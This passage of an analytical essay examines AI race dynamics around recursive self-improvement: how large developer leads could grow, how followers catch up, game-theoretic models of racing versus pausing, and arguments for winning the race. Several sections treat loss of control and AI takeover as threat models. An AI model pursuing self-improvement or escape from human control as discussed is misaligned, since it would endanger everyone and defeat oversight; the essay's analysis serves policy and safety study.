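| 10 times | 5.7 | about 1,000 | about 1 million |

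At the twofold speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic, a four-month lead amounts to a factor of 4, which is a good commercial position but far from world domination. The frightening numbers depend on a much bigger speed-up than anyone has measured.

It's also hard to know what "1,000 times more capable" would mean. If it means that the leader's AI software is 1,000 times more efficient, the lead is about ten doublings. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of 4.5 points per doubling on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is run by the research institute Epoch AI, so ten doublings would add about 45 points. Epoch AI's scores for GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) are about 33 points apart. Nobody knows whether each doubling would still add 4.5 points over so large a gap, but if it did, the leader would be further ahead of its rival than GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead of GPT-4.

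How long the speed-up lasts matters as much as how big it is. Suppose the easy gains run out after one month and the leader returns to its old pace. It then stays ahead by a factor of about 9.5 for three months, until the follower automates and has its own fast month, which brings the factor back to 2. If the fast period lasts a year, the thousandfold gap holds from month four to month twelve and has closed again by month sixteen. In both cases the leader has only a limited time to act on its larger lead.

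The example assumes a sudden jump to a constant faster pace, whereas in the growth model progress gradually speeds up or slows down after full automation. Suppose two developers have equal chips and one is four months behind the other. If ten doublings take 17 months, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 2.6 when the follower automates and about 14 when the leader completes its tenth doubling. If they take 60 months, the factor falls from about 2.5 to about 1.3 over the same ten doublings. Whether a lead grows by itself therefore depends on the same poorly measured exponents that determine whether there is an explosion at all.

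Chips matter more once the follower has automated too. If the speed-up is tenfold, as in the earlier example, and doubling the number of AI researchers makes research about 1.5 times as fast, a follower with half the leader's chips would do research at about two-thirds of the leader's speed. The gap of ten doublings would then grow to about twenty within a year. A follower with twice the leader's chips would catch up in about eight months. So a developer could automate second and still end up ahead, unless the leader had used its head start to prevent that.

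### How big are the gaps now?

The best public evidence on leads comes from comparing closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The lag rises to six months on a stricter test that requires the open model's estimated score to exceed that of the model it is catching. The average capability gap was 8 points on the index, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

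Four months is probably too low an estimate of how far open-weight models lag. They tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions aren't public, plausibly because their developers have tuned them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. It also finds that the gap has grown since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. The private figure may be too high, however, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, which sometimes serve them badly, and because OpenAI has access to most of the problems in one of the private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

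With a tenfold speed-up, a four-month lag would leave the follower behind by a factor of a thousand, and an eight-month lag by a factor of a million.

The leading closed developers are closer to one another, and the top-ranked developer has changed several times. By late April 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta each had a model scoring between 155 and 160 on Epoch's index, with overlapping margins of error. Judging by the models they have released, if one of those four automated its research tomorrow, its nearest competitor might be only weeks behind.

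A steady lag can also be falsely reassuring, because it measures only how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released only 3.4 months before it. On the same index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. In the worked example, the lag measured this way would be four months both before and after automation, while the gap in capability grew from 2 to 1,000. The gap in index scores is a better warning sign, though it covers only models that outsiders can test.

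### How followers catch up

One objection to the idea that self-improvement locks in a lead is that competitors can use the leader's models too. Suppose a company's sixth model builds its seventh, and the seventh builds an eighth, which the company then sells access to. A competitor can use the eighth model to build a ninth without having paid to develop the previous three, so it gets to the front for much less money. On this view, the better AI gets at AI research, the more a released model helps competitors catch up.

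In the worked example, if the leader sells each new model one month after starting to use it, the follower gets its tenfold speed-up three months sooner, when the leader is ahead by a factor of about 9.5 rather than 1,000.

The leader can respond by keeping its strongest systems for its own research and releasing only weaker ones, or narrow ones that excel at something other than AI research. It could also limit how much outsiders can use a model, since they would need a lot of computing power to run thousands of AI researchers. Epoch AI warns that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its four-month figure may understate the real gap.

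But keeping the best model private is expensive. Companies pay for chips partly with revenue from their best products, and customers can switch to good alternatives. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's more than $65 billion in annualized revenue. A company that kept its best system back for a year would be betting that faster research was worth more than the sales it lost. That might be a good bet if automation made research ten times faster, but it looks much worse at today's twofold speed-up.

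Followers can also imitate a stronger model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this, and hides its own models' full reasoning partly to stop competitors from training on it. Distillation works only on models that the follower can query, so it can't copy a system that the leader uses only internally.

A follower could catch up by stealing the leader's model. Anyone who steals its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained system, gets everything the model can do. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for an American lead, but he thought China had a clear path to being competitive unless American labs drastically improved their security. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports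 that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. That seems right for the model itself, but a thief still needs chips to run it on. If a follower stole the leader's latest model but had half as many chips, the two would start level, and four months later the leader would be ahead again by a factor of about 10.

Knowledge also spreads through people and papers. Researchers who change employers, as Jacob Coxon did between OpenAI and Anthropic, take with them what they know about failed experiments. A competitor that learns a method works has some idea of where to look, even without the kind of detail that Anthropic redacted from METR's review.

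### When sharing speeds everyone up

The objections above omit a drawback of hoarding, which is that the leader learns from the followers too. Burtsev (2026) models this in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Much as in the test that Cunningham and colleagues use, each developer has a number that must be above 1 for gains to build on themselves rather than fade. Gains can also pass between developers in Burtsev's model.

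Exchanging ideas can speed up progress at two laboratories while shrinking the leader's advantage. Suppose that one unit of extra progress at either laboratory leads, in the next cycle, to 0.8 units at the same laboratory and 0.4 units at the other. If both start with one extra unit, each has 1.2 units a cycle later, and the gains keep growing. Without the exchange, each has only 0.8 units, and the gains fade. If they exchange ideas but only one starts with an extra unit, it has 0.8 units after a cycle and its rival has 0.4, so its lead shrinks from 1 unit to 0.4. A leader that stopped exchanging ideas would protect its lead but might lose the feedback that made the lead valuable.

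Burtsev simulated larger versions. With closed laboratories, where the leader starts exactly at 1 and the laboratories learn little from each other, the leader pulls away gradually, and the first developer takes about 6.1 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. In an open network, where every member is below 1 but members learn a lot from each other, this takes about 2.8 years, even though they put in less effort. With rival blocs that work harder but learn from each other slowly, it takes about 4.5 years.

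He describes all these parameters as illustrative, so they shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The three cases also differ in effort and in how quickly gains return to research, so openness alone doesn't explain the differences in timing. The model does show that an open field could reach superintelligence sooner than a closed one while giving no single developer much of a lead. Someone who mainly fears one company dominating the world might welcome that outcome, but someone more worried about rapid progress would not.

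Burtsev's simulations of a single developer also show how much Bostrom's comparison of lead time with transition time depends on the strength of the feedback. When Burtsev varies only the feedback strength, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence takes from less than half a year to more than 50 years. A four-month lead is about three-quarters of the shortest transition and less than 1% of the longest.

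### From better AI to power over others

Even an enormous lead in AI is at first a lead in software. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that turning that lead into military dominance is much harder than people in AI tend to assume. An AI system might design a brilliant drone swarm, but someone still has to build the factories, organize production and make thousands of decisions about how an army will use it. Those decisions involve people who want different things and don't share what they know, and better designs don't solve that problem.

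Slow steps like these also make the leader's head start in time matter more than how far ahead its AI is in capability. Suppose it takes two years to turn a design into a working force. A rival four months behind in AI gets an equally good design four months later and, if its industry is as good, has its own force four months after the leader. Even if the leader is a thousand times ahead in AI throughout, its military lead is still four months, unless it uses its AI to speed up its own building or sabotage the rival's. Fearon thinks the most important military effects may come from making a defense industry radically more efficient, which he regards as more a political and organizational problem than a technical one.

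Cyberattacks are the obvious way to gain a military advantage without relying on factories. Fearon accepts that a country could have a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a while, if it could find every intrusion in its own systems and disable an enemy's command networks. He isn't sure whether this is realistic.

Nuclear weapons are Fearon's main reason for doubting that AI could let one country dominate others. They allow a country to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a weak country can deter a far stronger one. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Even the enormous American advantage in wealth and warheads hasn't made North Korea give up its weapons program. He sees no reason why wealth and strength produced by AI would give a country control over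 North Korea if wealth and conventional strength can't.

To escape this, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to succeed in an operation nobody could rehearse, against an enemy that could use decoys. Hacking the command systems might work for a time, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems came back, and countries can isolate those systems more thoroughly than they do now. A defense would have to stop missiles that can change course at random, and a country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities or hide them on the seabed.

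Aschenbrenner holds the opposite view, that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage". In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether advanced AI will break the deterrence that kept the United States and the Soviet Union from total war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can answer with confidence. They cite the suggestion that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could beat them. They add that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

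Fearon partly answers this. He doesn't claim to know what a superintelligence could do, but he argues that some limits would still apply to it. For example, it couldn't predict a private coin toss, so it couldn't predict an attack chosen by one. He makes an exception for an AI capable of near-universal mind control, which he considers fanciful. It is also hard to dispute his point that a government would have to risk its own cities on a plan it had never tried, however good the plan was.

 

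His argument, though, applies only to conquering or coercing countries that have nuclear weapons, which most countries lack. He expects AI to help early users seize disputed territory from weaker opponents. He has no settled view on AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Nor does a nuclear arsenal protect a country from a group that uses AI to take over its government from within. A leader could fall well short of Bostrom's "complete world domination" and still have far too much power.

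Governments will also act on what they believe about a rival's lead, whether or not they are right. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make a state quick to strike in a crisis.

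## When is it rational to start self-improvement because a rival might?

A developer could believe that recursive self-improvement is too dangerous to start and still start it because it expects a rival to. At the FAR.AI event in October 2026, some people described this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Others at the event, including Geoffrey Irving, disagreed. Conitzer modeled the situation as a small game and found that whether it is a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on how big the danger is and whether a second self-improvement process adds to it.

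### Conitzer's game

Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start a process of recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player that starts and nothing to the other. Each process also does expected damage r to both players. If the risks add up, two processes do damage 2r, and the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Player 2 starts | Player 2 refrains |
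|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 starts** | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| **Player 1 refrains** | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

The number r is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the size of the loss, divided by the benefit of starting. For example, a 10% chance of a loss 15 times as large as the benefit gives an r of 1.5. Two people who agree on the probability can therefore still disagree about r, because they may differ on how large the loss would be relative to the benefit.

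Starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. If r is below 1, starting is always the better choice. But if both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which beats the 0 they would get by both refraining only if r is below 1/2. Conitzer works through three values of r, shown here with player 1's payoffs:

| r | Both start | Only player 1 starts | Only player 2 starts | Neither starts |
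|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When r is 1/4, both players start and both gain. When r is between 1/2 and 1, for example 3/4, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each has a reason to start but both lose when they both do.

When r is above 1, as it is at 3/2, a selfish player refrains even if the rival has already started, because starting its own process would bring it more harm than benefit, in addition to the harm from the rival's. Conitzer thinks most people at the event would have put r much higher than 3/2. If they are right and the risks add up, a rival's decision to start gives a selfish player no reason to start too.

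### When a second process adds no risk

The risks might not add up, though. Suppose that self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process is then no more dangerous than the first, so the damage is r whether one player starts or both do:

| | Player 2 starts | Player 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 starts** | 1 − r, 1 − r | 1 − r, −r |
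| **Player 1 refrains** | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

If r is below 1, both players start and both gain, so the Prisoner's Dilemma disappears. If r is above 1, the best choice depends on the rival. If the rival refrains, a player does better to refrain too, because starting gives 1 − r, which is a loss. If the rival starts, the player suffers the damage either way, so it does better to start and collect the benefit. With an r of 3/2, it gets −1/2 by starting and −3/2 by refraining.

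Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. A hunter who doubts that the other will cooperate goes after a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its choice alone. Both players prefer mutual restraint, but each wants to hold back only if the other does too.

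Making the danger larger doesn't get rid of the bad outcome. Even if r were 100, a player would still do slightly better by starting if it was sure its rival would start.

Conitzer thinks refraining should be the natural default in this game, and he replaces the hunters with two tenants in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the duplex is flammable, a candle in either apartment will burn down the whole building. Someone living there alone would never light one. But if the neighbor is lighting candles anyway, giving them up won't protect the building.

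It seems crazy that two people would end up like this. The best explanation Conitzer can think of is habit. They may have burned tiny candles for years without trouble, and now the shops sell only huge ones, but each still expects the other to light one every evening. AI developers have likewise become used to everyone pushing ahead with less ambitious methods, so they expect everyone to push ahead with self-improvement too.

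Some public statements by the heads of AI companies fit a Stag Hunt better than a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each company would want to keep going even if all the others paused. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and replied, "I think so." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that he would prefer that, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. However, a chief executive can say this on a stage without committing to a pause.

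### Between the two extremes

Conitzer suspects the right model is somewhere between these two, but he doesn't work out the middle case. The extension that follows is not in his paper.

Let k be the extra damage from a second process, as a fraction of the damage from the first. If both players start, the damage to each is (1 + k)r. When k is 1 the risks add up fully, and when k is 0 the second process adds nothing. Three comparisons then determine what kind of game it is:

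- Against a rival that refrains, starting gives 1 − r instead of 0, so it pays if r is below 1.
- Against a rival that starts, starting gives 1 − (1 + k)r instead of −r, so it pays if r is below 1/k.
- Both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing if r is above 1/(1 + k).

| What the players face | Range of r | Range if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both start and both gain | below 1/(1 + k) | below 0.67 |
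| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1/(1 + k) to 1 | 0.67 to 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 1 to 1/k | 1 to 2 |
| Refraining is best whatever the rival does | above 1/k | above 2 |

As k gets smaller, the range of r that produces a Prisoner's Dilemma shrinks and the range that produces a Stag Hunt grows. When k is 0.1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only for values of r from about 0.91 to 1, and a Stag Hunt for values from 1 to 10.

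Nobody has measured k, but it probably depends on the source of the danger. If the main worry is that today's alignment methods won't work on much smarter systems, k is close to 0, because two laboratories using similar methods will probably succeed or fail together. If the main worry is accidents, theft or misuse, k is closer to 1, because each laboratory adds its own risk. People who fear a general failure of alignment should therefore worry most about ending up in a race that nobody wants to quit unilaterally.

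### Does the fear of losing justify going first?

The payoffs so far include no harm from a rival's success apart from the shared danger. Many people who favor racing think that being beaten would be terrible in itself. To include this, let d be the additional loss to a player that refrains while its rival starts, so that its payoff falls from −r to −r − d.

Once the harm of being beaten, d, is included, starting is the better response to a rival that starts if r is below (1 + d)/k. If k is 0.5 and d is 1, meaning that the harm of being beaten equals the benefit of starting, the Stag Hunt extends up to an r of 4 instead of 2. With the same d, if the risks add up fully, there is a Stag Hunt for r between 1 and 2, where refraining would otherwise be best whatever the rival does.

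If the rival refrains, however, there is nobody to lose to, so a player who starts first is still worse off when r is above 1, no matter how large d is. In this game, the fear of losing can therefore justify following a rival into self-improvement but not starting first.

This also assumes that starting protects a player from being beaten. If the rival is so far ahead that it will win anyway, the player suffers the loss d whether or not it starts, so d should not affect its choice.

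A forum post called *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result with a different model, in which whoever wins the race may lose control of its AI, a disaster for both sides. If both sides race, only the winner's AI matters, so a second racer adds no risk. Let q be the chance of disaster, W the value of winning safely and D the size of the loss in a disaster. The race changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt when q rises above W/(W + D). This threshold doesn't depend on how harmful it is to lose to the rival. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

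The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence couldn't work for AI unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". Amodei and Elon Musk have both put that probability at 10% or more. If they also think that disaster would be much more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, then by their own estimates they are in a Stag Hunt.

Fear of losing does make restraint more fragile. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability p that its rival will start. With r above 1 and k below 1, starting gives the better expected payoff if

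p > (r − 1) / ((1 − k)r + d)

If r is 1.5 and k is 0.5, a player that doesn't mind being beaten should start only if it thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to start. If d is 1, the threshold drops to about 29%. So a player that trusts its rival should refrain in both cases, but even a moderately suspicious one may start.

The formula treats p as fixed, but a rival may start because it sees others preparing to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that this is a crucial reason why racing is not in an actor's own interest. A developer that uses p to justify starting should at least ask how much its own actions raise p.

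Grace (2026) makes a more basic objection in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. The fact that many people are building AI very quickly doesn't mean that speed best serves their own interests. Grace compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. A city can't learn from watching the others whether the horses are full of treasure or soldiers.

In Conitzer's game, the number of people racing is evidence about p, but people often treat it as evidence that r is small. Grace points out that this mistake lets developers use "we have to win" to justify imposing large risks on everyone else, and giving up on coordination because their rivals supposedly can't be persuaded. Both arguments work only if the incentives are those of a race.

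But her image leaves out the shared danger. A horse full of soldiers mainly threatens the city that lets it in. If one city's horse could destroy every other city too, a city might not save itself by refusing its own, and what the other cities did would matter again, as it does for the tenants in the duplex.

### When developers choose how careful to be

In Conitzer's game, r is the same however the players behave, but developers who hurry can make the process more dangerous. *Self-improvement races*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, explains why this would be a particular problem for self-improvement. The changes that are guaranteed to work are only some of those that will probably work, so an AI system that is willing to take chances has more changes to choose from and can improve faster.

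Guarantees will probably be scarce because, by Rice's theorem, no general method can determine for every possible program whether it pursues a given goal. A cautious system could still limit itself to changes it can prove safe, but it would then fall behind one that tests each change and keeps it if it seems to work. CLR is writing about races between AI systems, but human developers face the same choice.

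*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this trade-off between speed and safety. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses its level of safety once. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. A safety level of 0.4 means a 40% chance of avoiding disaster.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a number from 0 to 1, called "enmity", to represent how much a team minds losing to a rival. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 minus the enmity, and a disaster at 0. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

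Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff would then also be just below s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity. It therefore overtakes if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader must keep its safety at or below Δ/e to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

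The formula also helps to explain the paper's finding that extra teams can raise the risk. With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer together. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random from some range, the average gap between the top two is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Extra information can also raise the risk. A leader that knows a rival is right behind it has to cut its safety almost to nothing, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result. However, the danger in this model comes partly from its assumption that no team thinks a disaster is worse than losing to its worst enemy, which leaves out the people who have the strongest reason to be careful.

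Information can also make a race safer, since a team that discovers it is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied how uncertainty about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. The RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites this work as evidence that changing what rivals know about each other can promote cooperation.

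Abraham and colleagues have a simpler model, in which two countries choose between normal and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all important tasks. If the benefits of being first are larger than the perceived risks of acceleration, the countries are more likely to accelerate. If the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. This change closely resembles the one from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt. But the model assumes that exactly one country will certainly develop AGI, so it leaves out the option of not building it.

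### When would a state prefer to pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes something closer to that option. In its model, two states compete to develop superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner paused, the AI is completely safe.

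Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both states suffer harm C. The model measures technological uncertainty with σ (sigma). When σ is low, a small advantage in capability or speed nearly determines who wins.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in a Stag Hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause whatever the other does. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these thresholds:

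| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Both pausing is stable if C is above | Pausing is best even against a racer if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If the winner takes everything and the outcome is fairly predictable, a mutual pause can hold once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. That is a low threshold for a catastrophe that could include human extinction. The states then remain in the Trust world until C reaches 8.9, so over most of this range their problem is mistrust. They can pause more easily when it is less certain who will win or when the prize for winning is smaller.

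Unequal states can find it harder to pause together, because the laggard has more to gain from racing. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both states race or both pause, and the other values are those in the first row of the table. The leader then prefers to pause if C is above about 1, whatever the laggard does. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10% to about 33% by racing while the leader pauses, and it prefers to do this if C is below about 3.7.

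The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, and it assumes that pausing makes AI perfectly safe, which favors pausing. Its claim that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful is also less well supported than its mathematics. That claim relies partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Still, the model is a good counterexample to the view that a moratorium always goes against a state's self-interest.

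The laggard might sometimes do best to pause first. If it can't win, racing only pressures the leader to hurry, and an accident would hurt the laggard as much as anyone. If it visibly stops, the leader can slow down too. This works only if the laggard gains nothing from having the second-best AI and prefers the leader's victory to an AI takeover. The leader must also believe that the laggard has really stopped and couldn't catch up if it started again. Even then, a pause of a few months might do little to make the AI safer. And as long as the leading developers are only weeks apart, few are likely to decide they can't win.

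*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also gives some reason to doubt that laggards will be careful. Each participant raced against one other over repeated rounds. In each round, a player could take one safe step, or an unsafe step that was 1.5 times as long and paid more. Unsafe steps built up a risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. Depending on the group, the maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

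The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either, but the opponent's previous choice did. In the data from 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe steps more often, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

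These patterns come from exploratory analysis done after the original predictions failed, so they need to be replicated. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the person who took it, while the main fear about self-improvement is that one developer's accident will hurt everyone. The result fits a Stag Hunt fairly well, but it is weak evidence about how a company or government would behave with much more at stake.

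### Decisions made in small steps

In all the formal models so far, each player decides once, as if a single button started self-improvement. Conitzer admits that this is mostly a convenient abstraction. Developers automate their research a little at a time, and some attempts at self-improvement will fail. He adds that people could make the decision more like a single choice by agreeing on a clearly defined red line.

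When players make their choices gradually, each can watch what the other does and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, anywhere from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

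In the simplest version, the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster tends to strike, is the same however far ahead of safety the firms are. There are then two cutoffs:

- Below a hazard of (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep to the pace of safety research for good, because each would gain by racing.
- Above (1 − g)α, the firms can keep to that pace, and racing forever is no longer stable.

Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable, much as in a Stag Hunt. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, this middle range covers hazards from 0.5 to 1. If safety research speeds up and g rises to 0.75, the range becomes 0.25 to 0.5. Firms facing a hazard of 0.6 might race forever in the first case but wouldn't in the second. So faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, as well as making AI safer at any given level of capability.

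The choice in the middle range can be close. In one example, a leader considers slowing to the pace of safety until its rival catches up, then racing again. If the rival races throughout, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 from this plan and 0.3448 from racing immediately. Slowing down would reduce its payoff by only about 1.5%, but a firm that cares only about profit would still race.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm whose rival sees its progress only after a delay can race for that long before the rival responds. With a four-month delay and a g of 0.5, it can build a lead equal to two months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. This is one reason outside checks on internal progress could help. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the delay is.

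Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, adds the question of trust. Each firm advances until it stops for good. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so a firm that has stopped can keep profiting from what it has without adding to the danger. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race ends before the danger gets too large, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and stop too. If firms learn of each other's decisions only after a long delay, both may keep going until disaster is certain.

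Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. With low trust, two rational firms always race until a disaster occurs. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race forever. With high trust, they are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring doesn't always help at moderate trust, because a firm that can quickly confirm its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

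In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single decision, and a close race leads them to cut corners. When a race involves many decisions, developers can also learn what their rivals are doing now and show restraint if their rivals do. That kind of information usually makes cooperation easier, so the model's warning about information is not a general argument for secrecy.

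### Many players who disagree about the danger

Real races also have more than two players. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to favour speed over safety and makes the AI that eventually arrives more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

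The players may also disagree about r. Suppose k is 0.5 in Conitzer's game, and an optimistic developer thinks r is 0.5 while a cautious one thinks it is 1.5. The optimist expects to gain by starting whatever its rival does, so it starts. The cautious developer would have refrained against a cautious rival, but once the optimist has started, it expects to do better by starting too. It then expects a payoff of −1.25, whereas it would have expected 0 if the optimist had shared its view. If it thought r was above 2, it would stay out, but the optimist's process would still put it in danger.

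With many developers, at least one is likely to be an optimist. Rendall and colleagues point to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines what happens to everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programs had little chance of reaching the frontier, but even a few serious competitors can create the problem. If the true r is above 1 and each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is below 1, the chance of at least one making this mistake is 19% with two developers and about 65% with ten.

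Reassurance can help developers in a Stag Hunt, because they want to refrain from starting as long as their rivals do. It won't stop a developer that expects to gain by starting first. Unless someone can change that developer's incentives, the only thing likely to stop it is evidence that the danger is greater than it thinks.

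## Is winning the race a sound plan?

Not everyone who wants to go first is optimistic about the danger. Some developers and governments accept that recursive self-improvement could go badly wrong, and conclude that the world will be safer if they are in front when it happens. Their case has five premises:

- Someone will build self-improving AI whatever our side does.
- It matters a great deal who builds it.
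- Our side can get a lead and keep it.
- Our side would spend that lead on safety and then use the AI well.
- Racing adds little risk of its own.

*Against racing to AGI* defines an actor as racing only if its main aim in AI is to reach AGI before anyone else by speeding up its own development. A country can therefore subsidize its AI industry, or try to keep a general technological lead over China, without racing in this sense.

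### The national case and the company case

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the national case in 2024. He expected superintelligence to be militarily decisive, so he thought the survival of the free world depended on the United States getting it before China. He also thought a lead would make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of it to do extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion. He expected that Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

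In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the top recommendation of 32, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The program would work through government contracts with AI companies, but the commission left the details to the executive branch. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. On the day the report came out, the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication, called the evidence for such a race "threadbare".

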